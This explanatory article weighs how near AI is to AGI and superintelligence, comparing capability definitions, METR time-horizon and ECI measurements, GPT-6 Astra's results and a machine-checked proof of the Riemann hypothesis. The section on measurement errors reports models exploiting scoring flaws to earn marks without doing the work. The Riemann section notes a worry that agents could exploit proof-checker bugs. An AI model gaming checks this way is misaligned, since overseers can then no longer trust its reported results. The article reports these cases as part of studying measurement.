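# How far AI systems are from superintelligence, and how to tell the public that a capability threshold is near

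## What superintelligence means, and which threshold a warning refers to

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several technology companies have made it their stated goal, and some of their leaders and researchers believe it is close. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer milestone, usually meaning an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Both are capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that a system either has or has not reached. Listeners cannot check a warning that superintelligence is near without knowing what level of ability the speaker means.

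Such warnings reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark agreed that superintelligence was close. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the same outlet that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Better definitions would not settle their dispute, because Mitchell was referring to a lower threshold than Tegmark and still considered it far off.

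A warning about superintelligence is hard to explain because people tend to judge AI by the product they used last week, while the warning concerns a system that does not yet exist. Between the two are frontier systems, the most capable in existence at a given date, some of which the public cannot use. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the company attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released. OpenAI wrote that month that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories.

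### Definitions of superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The current term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that some retellings omit.

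Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adopts that wording. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 71,000 people have signed its call for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. A reader who takes superintelligence to mean a better chatbot will misunderstand what the signatories want to stop. In its press release, the institute contrasted superintelligence with controllable AI tools for health,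 energy and education, which it favours.

These wordings place the threshold at different heights. Good compared the machine with any one person. "All humans" could mean each human separately or humanity working together, and Tegmark used the second meaning when he gave CBS News the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) likewise has in mind systems that could supplant companies and nations. Outdoing the whole mathematics profession, with its journals, seminars and division of labour, may be much harder than outdoing the best living mathematician. A warning that doesn't specify the comparison could therefore be true if it refers to individuals and false if it refers to people working together.

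The definitions also differ in the margin. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put "Artificial Superintelligence" in the top cell of a grid. The columns of the grid separate narrow systems, built for a clear set of tasks, from general ones that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The rows rank performance:

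- "Emerging" systems equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled human.
- "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert" systems reach at least the 90th percentile.
- "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 99th percentile.
- "Superhuman" systems outperform 100% of humans.

The last row has no equivalent of Good's "far" or Bostrom's "greatly". A general system that did slightly better than the best human at every such task would be a superintelligence by Morris and colleagues' definition, but not by Good's or Bostrom's.

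### Definitions of AGI, and one attempt to score it

AGI is harder to define, because "human-level" has no single meaning. Aguirre objects that the phrase leaves out which humans and which capabilities. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and placed several on their own grid. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGI, because they could handle an open-ended range of topics and tasks. That corresponds to the "Emerging" row. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues match to "Virtuoso", three rows higher. This difference in definitions explains a good deal of public confusion, because two people can agree on every fact about the systems and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

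A system's place on the grid can depend on the choice of test. In *What is AI superintelligence?*, Salim (2024) gave the example of DALL-E, an image generator. It might count as "Virtuoso", because it made pictures that 99% of people could not draw, or as "Emerging", because it made mistakes that no person would, such as mutant hands.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove this freedom. They count a system as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that is based on more than a century of statistical work on test results and underlies most major intelligence tests. They gave each ability a weight of 10% and divided it into narrower skills with sample tasks. For example, the system has to say what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on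 concrete (general knowledge) and name the topic of yesterday's conversation (long-term memory storage). A system with all the listed skills scores 100%, which they define as AGI. They applied the method to two OpenAI models.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
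| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A communicator should not describe the total as "57% of the way to AGI", because the points measure neither time nor difficulty, and the equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, like a person with amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) develops this concern by recomputing the total under a range of averaging rules, some of which penalise a weak ability more heavily. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, GPT-5's total is zero because one of its ten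 scores is zero.

Workarounds can hide from users how uneven a system's abilities are. For example, developers can partly make up for a system's inability to store new experience by letting it hold a very long text in its working memory, which makes it seem to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

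*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this definition highly for naming its comparison group precisely, but finds it unclear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it or must act on its own. Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed another taxonomy of human cognitive abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), partly because the lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to communicate.

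### Narrower thresholds

A claim about one kind of work is easier to check than one about all of cognition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses as a threshold the "automated coder", a system able to take over all the programming at a leading AI company. In principle, one could test this by checking whether the company still needs its programmers to write code.

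OpenAI has set its own thresholds. The lower one is an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. About a year in advance, OpenAI set September 2026 as the target date, and on 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this threshold. The next is an "automated AI researcher", still under human supervision, which the company aims to have by March 2028. Headlines can easily obscure the difference between the two. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that people at OpenAI still decide what needs doing, and that the company's figures show how much work it hands to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The figures do not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

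OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels for dangerous abilities, in December 2023, well before its models came near the highest levels. A model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in either of two ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. It may independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or it may carry out a complete attack on a hardened target given only a high-level instruction. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgement, though far less than "intelligence" does.

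Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the speed of its own AI progress because of AI. This comes closest to what Good was worried about, but it is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without the AI. Programmers might finish twice as much code without doubling the speed of research, if a shortage of computing time still delays experiments.

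None of these thresholds is superintelligence, but the ones that concern research matter because AI might automate AI research before it becomes superintelligent. In Good's argument, the superhuman machine comes first and then improves its successors. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "Recursive AI" that conducts the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input. They allow that it may arrive before or after AGI, and regard it as a possible route to superintelligence. On their account, a system that is good at AI research but unremarkable elsewhere could start the process. A speaker who says that "the threshold" is close may mean this one, and an audience that pictures a machine better than people at everything would misunderstand the warning.

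### GPT-6 Astra against four thresholds

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful case because people have made such different claims about it.

OpenAI judges that its Astra model has met the Critical cyber level. In August, the company could not rule this out (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step" (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

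Astra has not met the threshold of an automated AI researcher. OpenAI treats that as a goal for 2028.

We cannot tell from the evidence above whether Astra is AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Their scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's results on individual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems, are relevant to some of the ten abilities. Its high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, is evidence about on-the-spot reasoning, but the organisation behind the test cautions against treating success on it as proof of AGI. AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the dimensions. Long-term memory storage would be the first ability to test, because another zero there would limit the total score to 90% at best,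 however well Astra did on the others.

Astra has not reached superintelligence as the Future of Life Institute defines it. That definition covers essentially all cognitive tasks, so a system does not meet it if people remain as good as the system across a broad range of them. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI and expects machines to surpass people, told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. That is one expert's impression, but even the executives who made the boldest claims for Astra in September claimed that it was AGI, not superintelligence.

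So in the same month, the same model had crossed one threshold and fallen short of two others, and whether it had crossed a fourth was undecided. The question "How close are we?" can't be answered until someone specifies which threshold they mean.

### Raising the bar and lowering it

People tend to move vague thresholds, and the older habit is to raise them. Musser recalls that after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. In this "AI effect," observers stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Someone who reasons this way can never learn that a threshold is near, because each one no longer matters to them when a system passes it.

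Some revisions are justified, however, because researchers should replace a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might show its ability by passing for a human in written conversation. Morris and colleagues note that modern language models pass some versions of this test, and they conclude that it is inadequate because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Critics deserve more suspicion when they never said beforehand what would count. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about current AI, set a standard in advance. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus could therefore point to that list when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

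Huang's statement is an example of the opposite shift. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar statement about Astra, saying he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society observed that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. By the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig standard, they were right, but the threshold had been crossed about three years earlier. To meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, they would have needed to show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

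The same thing is starting to happen to the word superintelligence. In November 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he did not identify the model he meant or offer specific evidence. In a post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) carried in full, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robots to match an untrained eight-year-old. Neither argument fully fits the usual definition of superintelligence. A great proof alone shows superhuman or near-superhuman ability in only one field. LeCun's comparison with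 robots concerns physical skill, which a definition about cognitive tasks leaves out. His point about learning to drive in 20 hours is stronger, because learning quickly from little practice is a cognitive ability, and a system that greatly outperforms all humans ought to have it.

A company can also keep the word "superintelligence" but change its meaning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", as quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. But his 2025 essay on "personal superintelligence" described an assistant, available through smart glasses, that helps people reach their goals and be better friends. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* found the essay hard to reconcile with the word's ordinary meaning. People who have heard that superintelligence is already here, in the form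 of helpful smart glasses, have some reason to dismiss a researcher who later warns that it is dangerous and a few years away.

### What a good explanation leaves behind

People have understood a warning about a capability threshold when they can say what the threshold is, how fast AI systems are approaching it, how uncertain that estimate is, and what would change it. The warning succeeds if their beliefs match the evidence, regardless of how frightened they are. A listener who is calmer after learning that the threshold is further off than the headline implied has been informed as well as one who is worried for good reason.

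On its own, Tegmark's remark about being close to outsmarted doesn't give a listener a threshold, a date, a level of confidence, or the results that would change the date. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher gives a rough threshold and a date, March 2028. To supply the other two, the company would have to say how confident it is in that date and which results in 2027 would lead it to move the date earlier or later.

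## Measuring how far current systems have come

Judging how near a threshold is requires measuring what the best systems can do today. The most widely quoted measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. People often misread the figure, partly because "a time horizon of 16 hours" seems self-explanatory.

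### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They start with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks in the original set took people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

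The researchers then time people on the tasks. Most of the times come from paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. It uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.

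Next, the AI system attempts each task, currently six times. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, a logistic regression that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human takes. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from eight to sixteen. The curve falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

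For example, suppose the curve crosses 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 4 hours, which is roughly where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stood in early 2026. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Halving the task length twice makes the odds four times better, so each halving doubles them. The predicted chance of success on a task of *t* hours is then 16 / (16 + *t*). That gives 89% for a two-hour task and 33% for a 32-hour task. The chance reaches 99% only when the task is about ten minutes long or shorter.

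That last figure is only arithmetic. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result. But the example helps explain why Marcus objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low bar when the main problem with these systems has been reliability. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. If so, Marcus's objection applies much more to how capable the systems are now than to how fast they are improving.

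A system may always succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and always fail at others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task in the failing third does not help. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

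### The values since GPT-4

Most of the values below are METR's estimates, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
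| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from a different set of tasks. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure of a working week for Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from a report in The Information. That makes it weaker evidence than the rows above, and comparing it with the 16 hours for Mythos Preview would not give a reliable growth rate.

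METR calculates how long the horizon takes to double by fitting a trend to the series, and the result depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17-fold growth a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (about 7-fold), and about 196 days for the full series since 2019 (about 4-fold). Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update.

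The growth rate seems to hold across more kinds of work than the time horizons do. METR applied a rougher version of its method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A speaker who says that AI can do "16-hour tasks" is generalising from software, where the systems are unusually strong.

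### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 about 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The points have no meaning outside the scale, and no score corresponds to AGI or superintelligence.

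Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

As a rule of thumb, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, close to METR's 131 days. At 16.4 points a year, it would double about every 111 days, close to the 110 days reported in November. This agreement makes it less likely that the fast growth is a quirk of METR's tasks, but both measures could share a bias because they depend heavily on tasks with answers that are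 easy to check.

The index also helps show whether a dramatic result breaks the trend. Many people were alarmed when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Marcus pointed out that the model was not far off trend on the ECI, so it looked more like continued fast progress than a sudden jump.

There is better evidence for an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI examined four metrics and found that three accelerated around the time "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Another possible explanation is that it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. If the difference is due to training,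 progress has sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies train for.

Anthropic may have sped up again since then. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot test the finding because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

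### Extrapolating to a working month

If the trend continues, a doubling time can be used to estimate when the horizon will reach a given length. For example, a working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Reaching that from 16 hours requires 10.4-fold growth, or about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4). Reaching it from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which Naam puts at 4 hours, requires about 5.4 doublings.

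| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50% success | From 4 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 131 days | 15 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 35 months |

Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the six dates run from March 2027 to April 2029. All six use the same model and trends from the same organisation, and differ only in the year the trend starts and the success rate that counts as "able". Announcing one of these dates without stating both choices leaves out most of the uncertainty.

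The starting value matters less here. If the 80% horizon was really three hours, the wait in the right-hand column is one to three months longer. The November figures point towards the early end of the range for 50% success. Going from a 40-hour working week to a working month takes 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months each. Counting from Astra's release, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2027.

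We cannot tell from the curve alone whether the trend will continue. In 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling would take less time than the last. It has seen no sign of growth slowing. But as METR notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, and small differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where the curve will flatten.

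These extrapolations can also be too cautious. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her central forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster growth, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. If Astra's reported horizon of a working week is right, it is already at the upper edge of her range.

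### Why a long horizon is not superintelligence

Even a one-year time horizon would not show that a system was superintelligent, meaning that it greatly outperformed all humans. It would show only that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a competent contractor a year. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it, so a task that no human can finish has no length on this scale, and the scale cannot record abilities beyond those of people.

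METR says that a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. An employee who has worked on the same software for years might need far less time. This is one reason METR gives for why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs also involve other people, and a program cannot score how well someone does those jobs.

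METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system with a horizon of a week in programming might have a horizon of minutes in another field. Marcus's example of a task outside programming is watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly. A long horizon in one field is therefore only limited evidence of how close a system is to superintelligence.

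METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A system therefore can't reach a long horizon just by doing a lot of work. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated program in which each fix reveals a new fault.

A long horizon is more relevant to the narrower thresholds. A system that could very reliably complete a month of programming work would be much closer to an "automated coder" than today's systems are, even if it could not follow a film.

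### How the measurements go wrong

The most obvious problem for METR has been a shortage of long tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's central estimate for the model was 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month. According to Lee, David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR also has to guess the human time more often for long tasks.

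A very wide interval is therefore a sign that a model is becoming too capable for the test to measure, which is called saturation. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus replied that Mythos Preview had saturated the test only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80%. He has a point, because the model's 80% horizon of about four hours was well inside the range that METR trusted. That makes the 80% horizon the better figure to quote for a model near the top of the scale.

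Cheating can distort a score even more. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring to get marks without doing the work. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs, then decides how to count them. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. Timing the tasks more precisely would not narrow that gap, and a news report that gave only one of the three figures would mislead its readers.

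Mistakes in the test are harder for outsiders to see. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its estimates. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This is too harsh on the trend, which the ECI broadly supports, but he has good reason to doubt that the hours describe what AI can do in an office.

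Finally, scores depend on the software around the model. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its test with unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The standard result is the right one for comparing models, though the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do when its developer equips it well. A reader who compares an old score from the standard software with a new one from the other software will overestimate how much the model improved.

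The best system scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched in March, which looked like strong evidence of what AI could not do. Six months later, the higher of Astra's two scores was close to the maximum. A low score can go out of date within months, so its date matters when it is used to argue that a threshold is far off.

### Tests that resemble real work

The tasks behind most of these scores are much tidier than ordinary work. Witkin lists several of the differences that METR's researchers acknowledge. A program scores every answer, none of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others, and few require the system to use a limited resource efficiently or penalize it heavily for a mistake. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

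Some of the best evidence about untidy work comes from the update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on the shorter ones, so by this measure the length of task the agents could handle at a given, fairly low success rate at least doubled in about seven months.

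Astra has a horizon of about a working week, meaning it completes roughly half of METR's tasks of that length. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of tasks that take two to four hours, which is less than a tenth as long.

Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He estimates the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is compatible with the gains on long tasks, because agents can get better at difficult work while still failing a fair share of easy work.

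Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. That would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. However, Naam's comparison is weakened because its longer horizons are inferred from an index, not measured directly. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the success rates would understate the progress.

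Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, 35% when launching a training run, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single average would hide which work a researcher can mostly hand over and which still needs close attention.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another, the systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long called for more realistic tests, welcomed the change and said the results did not surprise him.

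Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing a complete research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that an agent can write all the code for a project and still not produce research that an expert would accept.

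METR has also tried measuring real research in money, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human work, a figure it regards as very uncertain.

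Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the best models of August 2025, turned out to be random noise. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Those gains are small, but the contestants had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies.

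## Arguments that the remaining distance is short or long

People who accept all these measurements can still disagree about how near superintelligence is. Those who think it is close point to what the best systems have achieved in mathematics and to the help AI already gives AI researchers. Those who think it is far off point to abilities the systems lack and to how slowly organisations change.

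### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) whose real part is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and those results no longer need that assumption.

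Alpöge posted a short note and about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small program called the kernel does the checking, working from basic logical axioms. The kernel is a conventional program that follows fixed rules, so it does not share the weaknesses of a language model.

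Such a check can still mislead if the code proves a slightly different statement, relies on an extra assumption, or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, addresses the first problem by using the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses the second, finding that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

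Bugs in proof checkers were a concern because AI models had become good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He considers this worry theoretical so far. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

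The evidence that the theorem is true is very strong. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, the result could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the announcement came the week Anthropic went public, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without relying on the company.

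Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but according to Sutherland the verified theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to some other functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, that extension relies on three additional assumptions, and someone still has to confirm that they match the published theorems they stand for.

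### What mathematicians do not yet understand

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was. Alpöge's note did not help much. One expert said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the only reason to take it seriously was the Lean code.

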